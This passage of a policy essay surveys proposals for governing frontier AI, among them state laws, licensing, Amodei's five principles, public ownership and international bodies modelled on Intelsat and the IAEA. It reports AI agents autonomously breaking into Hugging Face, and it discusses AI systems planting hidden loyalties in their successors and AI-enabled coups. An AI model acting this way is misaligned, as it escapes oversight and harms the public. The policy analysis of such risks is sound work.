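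The amended RAISE Act still goes further than SB 53 in a few ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations can cost $3 million. The law also creates an office to oversee large developers, at their expense, within the department that supervises New York's banks and insurers. This placement is promising because the department's staff are used to examining reluctant companies. But the office cannot block a model, and its duties do not begin until 1 January 2027.

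### Federal law and the Federal Trade Commission

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI safety. In September 2026, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have required review of frontier models. Duball reports that President Trump still opposed federal legislation at the end of that month. His executive order on AI earlier in the year did not require testing, and Dario Amodei complained about this in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

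Republicans have also tried to stop states from regulating AI themselves. A 2025 budget bill included a proposed ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. SB 53 and the RAISE Act could therefore lose some of their force before anyone finds out how well they work.

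The FTC has begun to use its general consumer protection powers instead. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and told the company that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

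The FTC's powers are better suited to deception than to dangers that a company discloses. If a company falsely tells customers that it monitors every agent, that is a fairly ordinary case of deception. If a company openly announces that it will train a dangerous model, the FTC would have to show that the training was "unfair", meaning that it was likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits. The agency would also need a court order to stop the training. It usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, though it can negotiate an order and seek large penalties if the company breaks it.

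Private lawsuits add some pressure. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, filed in San Francisco under a California computer crime law. The plaintiffs argue that the autonomy of OpenAI's agents does not excuse the company. Such a case may make companies more careful, but a lawsuit comes after the harm, and no company could pay for the worst harms people fear from AI.

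### A mandatory safety committee

Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require every AI startup's board to have a safety committee. They see the unusual structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as full of conflicts of interest, and worry that companies may neglect ordinary governance while pursuing a public mission. A safety committee would fit inside a normal board, so it would not need a charity or a trust. It would also be harder to abandon than the committee each company promised to convene under the Accord.

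Delaware law already pushes boards to monitor their company's most important risks. In 2015 contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people, and shareholders sued the directors. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the case could proceed, because the shareholders alleged that the board had no committee, regular process or schedule for hearing about food safety, the company's most important risk. The same reasoning should apply to an AI company whose board never discusses loss of control. The standard is low, though, since directors who make a good-faith effort to monitor the risk will normally win.

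Requiring a company to have a risk committee does not ensure that it manages risk well. After the 2008 crisis, Congress made large American banks set up a risk committee with at least one expert in risk management. Silicon Valley Bank had a risk committee, but went without a permanent chief risk officer for much of 2022 and collapsed in March 2023. A law for AI companies would have to require a committee and specify its powers. At a minimum, the committee should be able to halt training, internal use and release, and to hire its own experts.

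The law would also have to deal with founders who control the board. The FTC did so in 2019, when it settled a privacy case against Facebook. The company paid $5 billion and had to create an independent privacy committee whose members Mark Zuckerberg could not remove on his own. A safety committee at Meta or SpaceX would need the same protection.

Companies could avoid a Delaware rule by incorporating elsewhere, as Musk did when he moved SpaceX to Texas in 2024. A federal requirement would prevent that, though it would depart from the American practice of leaving most company law to the states.

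### Licences for large training runs

Under a licensing system, a company has to show that it is ready before it starts, whereas usually officials have to show that a model is dangerous. For a large training run, the company might submit its security arrangements, its plan for monitoring the model, its tests for dangerous abilities and the results that would make it stop. The regulator could refuse the licence, attach conditions, or suspend the licence if the company broke them.

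In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed licensing in 2023, and in 2025 they introduced a bill to bar companies from releasing the most powerful models without taking part in a federal testing programme. Companies that broke the rule would be fined at least $1 million a day. Many supporters of open models oppose licensing because a regulator might refuse to approve open releases at all, since nobody can easily control what other people do with a model they have downloaded.

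The history of drug regulation offers a strong argument for acting before release. In 1960 an American manufacturer applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that later proved to cause severe birth defects. Under the law at the time, a drug could go on sale if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, could delay the sale without proving that the drug was dangerous, and she kept replying that the evidence was incomplete until doctors abroad discovered the harm.

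The FDA had not approved thalidomide for sale, but the manufacturer had sent tablets to more than a thousand American doctors for research, which needed almost no permission. Some children were born with defects as a result. Congress gave the FDA control over trials in 1962. The research exemption in the EU's AI Act leaves a similar gap, and requiring a licence to train advanced AI would close it.

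Requiring approval can also block or delay good products. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Later researchers have disputed how much of the fall the law caused, but patients did wait longer for some good medicines. AI licences would also delay good models.

Deciding which training runs need a licence is also hard. The obvious measure is the number of calculations, which a regulator can estimate from the chips and time involved, but it becomes less reliable as methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for two years, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-calculation model with an eighth of the computing,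 or 1.25 × 10²⁵ calculations. A threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would miss that model, but a regulator who kept lowering the threshold would have to license more and more developers, including university laboratories. A sensible law would use the amount of computing to decide who has to talk to the regulator, and test results to decide who needs a licence.

### Private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that the government license private regulators to supervise AI companies. The government would set the result it wanted, such as a maximum rate of serious incidents, and every AI company would have to buy supervision from one of the regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and could pay enough to attract people who would not work for a ministry. The government would monitor the results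 and take away the licence of any regulator that failed.

This could address the shortage of public expertise, but companies would be tempted to choose the most lenient regulator. Credit ratings are a worrying precedent. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that the two leading agencies' ratings became more generous and less informative as a third agency, Fitch, took business from them. The government could instead assign regulators to companies at random, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, but that would remove most of the competition the proposal depends on. Results would also be hard to measure, because a private regulator could look excellent for years before failing to prevent a disaster.

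California considered a voluntary version in 2025. SB 813 would have let state-licensed private bodies certify AI developers, giving those developers a defence against some lawsuits. The bill did not become law that year. This protection might have encouraged companies to join quickly, but it would have weakened the courts' role while the new kind of regulator was still untested.

### Amodei's five principles

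Amodei's November essay turns his September call for a slowdown into an outline for legislation, which Stanton (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The essay builds on Anthropic's framework of June 2026, in which, according to The Decoder, Amodei compared testing AI models to mandatory aircraft inspections.

| Principle | What a law would require | Closest existing arrangement |
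|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | SB 53, which focuses more on release |
| Testing | Tests by government agencies or testers they license, with a government power to block release, training or internal use | The Commission's power to withdraw a model from the EU market |
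| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access at every frontier company | Voluntary at Anthropic and, in a narrower form, OpenAI |
| Speed limit | A waiting period before a much more capable model can help to improve its successors | Anthropic's own wait of 14 days |
| Pacing | Limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | None |

The power to block training and internal use would be the biggest change, because it would give an outsider the authority to stop this work, which no company has granted and no current American law provides. Amodei wants decisions to follow a defined administrative process, so that officials cannot make them secretly or arbitrarily.

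The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Amodei suggests a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has started with 14 days and delayed training its next model from November to January. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

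How much a waiting period slows development depends on its length. Suppose, for illustration, that the first model takes 120 days to build and each model helps build its successor in half the time. Six models would take 120, 60, 30, 15, 7.5 and 3.75 days, or about 236 days in total. A 14-day wait before each of the last five would add at most 70 days, and a 75-day wait would add at most 375. The actual delays would be shorter because staff could keep working with older models during the wait.

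Häggström is therefore right that 14 days would not add much time overall, but most of the effect would come late. A 14-day wait adds little when a model takes four months to build, but it more than quadruples the time for the last model, when people would have the least chance to understand what was happening. The more serious weakness is that two weeks is too short for a thorough outside review. Even METR's lightweight review in October took far longer to appear. A wait of 60 to 90 days would at least let evaluators report their first findings before the new model was put to work.

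A speed limit would also be hard to enforce. Engineers use AI for nearly everything, and a model that fixes a bug in training software is arguably helping to build its successor. Inspectors would probably have to check which models the research teams have access to, which is easier than judging the purpose of each task.

Pacing is the least developed of the five proposals because it has an aim but no mechanism yet. A regulator would need an agreed way to measure progress and would have to decide whether to let a company that had fallen behind catch up.

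Amodei also takes positions on two matters that could undo the rest. He wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and says that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued for negligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both positions, although he considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. In June, Anthropic had left itself slightly more room by saying in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it would accept a federal law overriding state rules on the same safety functions if that law was at least as strong as the company's own framework.

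*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Their prospects depend largely on the Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto would require a two-thirds vote in each house. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may be willing to cooperate after seeing the consequences of inaction.

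### Expertise and speed

Regulators will always have fewer specialists than the companies they supervise. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* that the EU's AI Office gained 38 staff for its new role in July 2026. Christoph cites the research group Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The models may be several generations ahead of today's by then.

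The shortage of experts means the rules need careful design, but it doesn't justify having none. Kelsey could not have repeated the manufacturer's research on thalidomide, but she could see that the manufacturer had not answered her questions in its application. A regulator who can insist on evidence needs far fewer experts than one who has to find the flaw alone. Regulators can also recover their costs from developers, as New York will, and hire outsiders for particular tests, as the Commission can.

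Legislation is slow as well. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. ChatGPT appeared in between, and lawmakers had to add most of those rules late. The EU partly solved this problem by putting the duties in the Act and the details in the code, which took about ten months to write. The Commission can also change the computing threshold without a new law. But flexible details help only if the duties are broad enough, and a code cannot cover research that the Act exempts.

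### Capture and political misuse

Like the Accord, laws could end up favouring the companies that help write them. Karpf's worry that evaluators will seek jobs at the companies they assess also applies to regulators. However, in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US securities regulator who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps to demonstrate their skill. There were exceptions, and AI testers who join the companies they tested may behave differently. Requiring a waiting period before such moves and publishing the reasons for each decision would reduce the risk with few drawbacks.

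Political misuse of the power to block models is the more frightening possibility. An official could threaten to block a model unless the company supports the president, censors an opponent or takes on military work. In early 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift certain limits on military use of its models. A federal judge temporarily blocked the label in March, finding that the government had probably retaliated unlawfully. The FTC now offers less protection against political pressure because Trump dismissed both of its Democratic commissioners in 2025.

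No law can rule out the abuse of a power to halt AI work, but a narrow power is harder to abuse than a broad one. The law could list the dangers that justify a halt, require written evidence, make emergency orders expire after a few weeks, give the company a quick appeal to a court, and deny officials any say over a model's political opinions. Governments without such a law can still pressure AI companies, as the Defense Department did when it threatened Anthropic without a licensing regime. A company would find it easier to challenge a decision made under clear rules.

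### Development moving elsewhere

The EU's rules depend on where a company sells its model, so a company cannot escape them by moving its laboratory. It can, however, stop selling in the EU or delay its release there. In 2024 Apple delayed several AI features in Europe and Meta withheld some of its models, both blaming European regulation. Europeans lose access to products when this happens, but few companies would permanently give up a market of about 450 million people.

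A company could avoid a licensing rule for training runs by renting computing in another country. But a US law could cover American companies wherever they train, and the most advanced chips come from a few suppliers that the United States and its allies can influence. Relocating thousands of researchers to escape such a law would also be harder than renting computing abroad. California's experience is mildly encouraging, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic left after SB 53, though the law requires little of them and OpenAI has promised the state's attorney general that it will stay.

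Chinese developers are harder to regulate from abroad, because a laboratory that trains on its own chips and sells only in China has little reason to comply with EU, Californian or US federal rules. Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with stricter export controls on chips, limits on China's remote use of foreign data centres, and better protection of American models against theft and copying. These measures might preserve enough of a lead for American companies to slow down somewhat, but they would not make Chinese laboratories any safer.

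## National projects and international bodies

A regulator can limit what a private company does with AI, but the company still chooses what to build. Some proposals would give that choice to a government, or several governments acting together. Either arrangement would address the complaint that nobody elected the people in charge, and an international body might bind Chinese laboratories, which American and European regulators can barely reach. Either would also concentrate a great deal of power.

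### Owning the companies

Public ownership of AI companies has supporters at opposite ends of American politics. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the federal government to take half of each major AI company, a portfolio worth about $7 trillion, according to *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026). President Trump said in June that a partnership with the companies "would be a beautiful thing", according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) goes further. He likens the technology to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it should not belong to oligarchs.

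A government could own half of a company without controlling it. If the government took half of Anthropic's Class A and Class N stock and nothing else changed, it would have about a quarter of the general vote, so the founders could outvote it, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would still elect most of the directors. At OpenAI, the Foundation would still appoint the whole board. A law meant to give the public a say over dangerous models would have to add board seats or a veto.

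In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) warns that Sanders's plan would also give the government a financial incentive to make sure the companies never fail. If safety officials delayed a model and AI shares fell by 10 per cent, a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion. In 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chip maker Intel, without a board seat. A similar stake in an AI company would be close to the worst arrangement for safety, because the government would lose money from a delay and have no power to order one.

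### A state-led project

A government could instead run the work itself. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The Army owned the Manhattan Project plants that made material for the first atomic bombs, and companies such as DuPont built and ran them. In an AI version, the government could own the data centres and model weights and pay researchers at the existing companies to train the models.

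| | Government stake | Contract project | Full nationalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government holds | Shares | Computers and model weights | The whole company |
| Who authorises training and use | Company executives | A government official | A public agency |
| Main checks | Other shareholders, regulators | Congress's budget, courts, contractors who refuse | Congress, courts |

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a good American model for dividing these powers. It moved nuclear work from the Army to a commission of five civilians, which owned the country's bomb material. The commission could make weapons only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year. Congress set up a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five members of either house from the same party. The commission had to keep this committee "fully and currently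 informed".

Under similar rules for AI, commissioners would have to approve each training run above a set size and each new internal use. Military use would also need the president's consent. A bipartisan committee would see the same test results as the commissioners. The commissioners would need more protection from dismissal than the Federal Trade Commission's members had, or a president could remove those who voted against a training run.

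American courts can stop the government from taking over companies without legal authority. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authorization from Congress. Courts are weaker once a project is secret. In 1953 the same court let the Air Force withhold a report on a fatal air crash even though no judge had read it. When the victims' relatives obtained the report decades later, they found evidence of negligence and little that looked like a military secret.

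The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, and Congress split it up in 1974 because the two jobs conflicted. An AI project under orders to stay ahead of China would have the same conflict if it certified its own models, so a separate body should approve its training.

R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control. This is true, but Congress put atomic energy under government control in 1946, and few people today would prefer private ownership of atomic bombs. A better objection is that AI, unlike a bomb, is useful in almost every business, so government control of it would reach far beyond weapons.

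### Four international models

Proposals for international control of AI mostly borrow from four older designs, one of which nobody ever built.

| | Members | Voting rule | Verification | Powers over members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection: International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), 1957 | About 180 states | One vote each; a board of 35 handles most breaches | Inspectors visit sites and measure nuclear material | Can report a breach to the UN Security Council and cut off assistance |
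| Joint research: CERN, 1954 | 12 European states at first, 25 now | One vote each | None, but it publishes its results | Almost none over their own research |
| Jointly owned enterprise: Intelsat, 1964 | 19 countries on the original list | Votes in proportion to expected use | Open accounts; approval of ground stations | Can refuse a ground station or suspend a member that does not pay |
| Exclusive control: Baruch Plan, 1946 | All states, in principle | No veto on punishing violations | Inspection, plus ownership of dangerous plants | Could forbid national programmes and punish violators |

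The IAEA shows that rivals will accept inspectors, but that inspectors are not enough to stop a country from building nuclear weapons. Before 1991 it missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, partly because it mostly visited sites that Iraq had declared. It did find that North Korea was violating its safeguards agreement, and reported this to the Security Council in 1993. Ten years later, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. An AI inspectorate that relied on the Security Council would be weaker still, because the countries it would most need to inspect, the United States and China, both have a veto there.

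*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs, track AI chips, and inspect how people use them. Inspectors could count chips and data centres, since few companies make advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. But a chip training a forbidden model looks much like one serving customers, and a thief can copy a model's weights, which is impossible with plutonium.

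Rosenbacke and colleagues point to a hopeful precedent, the 1987 treaty under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites. The two sides destroyed more than 2,600 missiles. The treaty lasted about three decades, which would be a long time in AI, and ended in 2019 after each side had accused the other of violating it.

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has the best research record of the four. Its members pay according to national income but have one vote each, and its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. *Building CERN for AI* (2025), from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out a design for a European-led laboratory based on CERN. The laboratory's members could decide together which AI models to train, but they would have no say over anyone else's, so the laboratory might simply become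 another competitor. Publishing everything about a model that could help somebody make a weapon would also be reckless. CERN's design is better suited to shared work on safety and testing than to controlling AI development.

### One vote at Intelsat

Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites, a technology with commercial and strategic value. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat's early voting rules gave the United States primary control while leaving its allies real influence. The rules are in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966).

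Each member's votes equalled its quota, or share of the costs. The United States had 61.0 votes, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.0. Twelve smaller European members had 9.9 between them. Most questions needed a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. But 14 kinds of important decision needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had, or 73.5 votes.

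The choice of satellite type for the global system was one of the 14 decisions for which the United States needed extra votes. It needed 12.5, but this fell to 8.5 if the members had not decided within 60 days.

| Who votes with the United States | Extra votes | In the first 60 days | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 8.4 | Fails | Fails |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | Fails | Passes |
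| Britain and Canada | 12.15 | Fails | Passes |
| Britain and France | 14.5 | Passes | Passes |

All the other members had only 39 votes combined, so none of these decisions could pass against the United States. If the Europeans voted as a bloc, the United States could get only 8.5 votes from other members, exactly enough to win after 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay the satellite but not prevent it. The same applied to certain budgets, contracts and launches. On other important matters, such as the price of using the system, the threshold stayed at 12.5 votes, so a united Europe could block a decision indefinitely.

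Governments signed the Intelsat agreement in 1964, and its satellites covered the whole world by 1969. To get the agreement quickly, they promised to renegotiate it later, and from 1973 new rules capped the American vote at 40 per cent. The United States accepted partners because it wanted influence in developing countries and needed other governments to allow ground stations. The Soviet Union stayed out and launched a rival system, which stayed small, whereas a rival AI project in China would not.

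### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a tentative plan based on this history. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later. The founders would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to build the models.

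The United States would own 52 per cent and the other founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models, and the project would sell the remaining 23 per cent. Major decisions, which include what values to train into a model and whether to deploy it or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. Most other decisions would need a simple majority. Starting a training run is not among the examples of major decisions, so the United States might be able to start one alone.

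The United States could meet the two-thirds rule alone if companies bought enough shares, because those shares would carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes left, or 67.5 per cent. It would then be restrained only by the requirement for support from six founders.

The physical safeguards are more original. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. If each government could use a switch alone, New Zealand could stop the most powerful AI project in the world. The project would also encrypt the weights, if technically feasible, and divide them among the founders, so that six founders would have to agree to unlock them. Both measures would make it harder for the United States to take over the project, but the United States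 might not sign a treaty that gave small allies so much power. Intelsat's members could leave on three months' notice. An AI treaty would need stricter withdrawal terms, because a departing member might take knowledge of the models with it.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In June 1946 the American representative Bernard Baruch proposed that a UN authority own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb, beginning with uranium, and that no country be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and also objected to losing its veto. Ten of the 12 countries on the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

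*Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes something similar for AI. Only one secure laboratory in the world would be allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member countries would ban all other such work. This would end the race between companies if every capable country joined.

Agreeing on who concedes first would be as difficult as it was in the 1946 talks on atomic weapons. China would be unlikely to close its laboratories while American companies kept their best models, and the United States would be unlikely to hand over those models before inspectors had examined China's data centres. The two could make small concessions in stages, with each checking that the other had complied before going further. That would take years, which might be too slow, since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb only three years after the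 1946 talks began.

### Whether one project makes a coup easier

A single project may also be dangerous to the people who create it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers the narrower danger that a few people use AI to seize power over a country. Even dictators need soldiers and officials to obey them, and those people can refuse. AI could remove that obstacle by replacing them.

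| Danger | How it could happen | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to one leader | Military robots obey the head of state even when an order is illegal | Train AI to follow the law, and let nobody command enough military AI for a coup |
| Secret loyalties | An executive has AI systems hide a loyalty in their successors, which the army later buys | Independent audits of models, data and code; several suppliers of military AI |
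| Exclusive access | A few officials keep the best tools for hacking and strategy to themselves | Share access with auditors, legislators and many staff, and log how people use it |

Centralising AI development makes hidden loyalties in AI systems harder to prevent. If one project is far ahead, nobody outside it may know how to find a hidden loyalty, and the AI systems that help audit its models could share it. Several projects at a similar level could check each other's models.

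*AI-Enabled Coups* advises governments to avoid a single project unless they need one to reduce other risks. If they do create one, it recommends that they partner with companies rather than nationalise them, that several organisations sell access to the models, and that legislators, courts and preferably allies oversee the project. No official inside the project should be able to make important decisions alone.

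The Manhattan Project shows how fragile oversight by an ally can be. In 1943 the United States and Britain secretly agreed not to use the bomb against other countries without each other's consent. Most members of Congress still did not know about the agreement in 1946, when Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from most American nuclear information. A similar promise to allies about AI would need to be a published treaty.

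Private companies pose the same danger, and *AI-Enabled Coups* lists their leaders among the people most likely to attempt a coup. A chief executive with voting control already answers to fewer people than a president does. But *Thoughts on AGI and world government* points out that a government can take over a company that is becoming too powerful. Nobody inside the country can do that to the government's own project. This advantage disappears if officials notice too late, or if the company's AI already runs the systems they would need to stop it.

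Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds it very unclear whether centralising Western AGI development would be good or bad overall, but tentatively leans towards bad because it would concentrate power. That seems right for now. No one has yet used advanced AI to stage a coup, so the case rests on reasoning about what AI could do, but a monopoly would be very hard to undo if that reasoning proved correct. Several developers under a public body that can halt any of them would provide much of the restraint of a single project with less concentration of power.

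### Asking the public

Governments and companies have also asked ordinary people what AI should do. In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen people hear from experts, discuss a question over several days and make recommendations. The companies' experiments have mostly been shorter and held online.

| Organiser | Who took part | What they considered | Did it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a chatbot | No; Anthropic later gave Claude one principle from it, on disability rights |
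| Meta and Stanford University, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | How chatbots should behave | No |
| Belgian government, 2024 | 60 randomly chosen residents | AI policy for the EU | No |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in several countries | Whether they agreed with its rules for model behaviour | No; OpenAI changed some rules |

Anthropic's experiment went furthest technically. Participants proposed and voted on principles, and researchers trained a model on the result. About half of the principles overlapped with the company's own. The model was less biased than a comparison model and about as capable, which is good evidence that a company can use public input to train a working model. But none of the companies asked participants whether it should train a more powerful model or how much risk of catastrophe was acceptable.

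A citizens' assembly can matter without legal power if politicians have to respond to it. In Ireland, 99 citizens recommended ending a near-total ban on abortion. Parliament studied their report, the government called a referendum, and in 2018 about two-thirds of voters agreed. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of 150 citizens on climate policy "without filter", then rejected three of them straight away and weakened others.

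An assembly could settle the questions behind decisions to release AI models, such as how likely a disaster must be before a company has to stop, or how long patients should wait for a useful model while evaluators test it. It could not decide within a week whether to release a particular model. After the assembly reports, a regulator could have 90 days to adopt its answers or publish reasons for refusing. AI companies should not choose the experts or write the questions, because participants can only judge the options they are given.

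### What exists now

No international body can currently order an AI company to stop anything. The closest thing to a global institution is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 over American objections. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, days before governments met in Geneva for the first UN dialogue on AI governance. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) says the report described a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence to act but may not have clear evidence until it is too late.

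The panel then moved faster than UN bodies usually do, publishing an assessment two months after the public learned who was behind the Hugging Face break-in. In the assessment, summarised in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. It also concluded that stopping this incident did not show that people could control more capable agents.

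The panel's work is valuable because the panel does not sell AI and its members come from every region. But its mandate excludes military AI, and it cannot demand documents, enter a laboratory or tell governments what to do. The UN's climate panel has worked similarly since 1988. It has built wide agreement on the science, but annual global carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half since its first report.

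The United States and China are working on a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed this to Chinese officials on 20 September and kept export controls on chips out of the discussion. Days later, at a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the two countries agreed to set up the line and to hold further talks by November, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

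On 10 November, Bessent still described the U.S.-China AI incident line as a plan. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that he said the wider talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep humans in charge of them. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that two days later the governments were still developing the line and also planned to exchange methods for testing models.

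Even with a working hotline, a government can only share what it already knows. If one had existed in July 2026, American officials could not have used it to explain the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. California's 15-day limit for reporting most critical incidents is far too long for this purpose. The other side also has to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

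Both problems have partial remedies. Each government could promise to send a first notice within a day, even if it did not yet know the cause, and require its companies to report quickly enough to make that possible. Technical staff could also use the line routinely, so that a call would not look like a sign of crisis. Washington and Moscow have tested their hotline every hour for decades.
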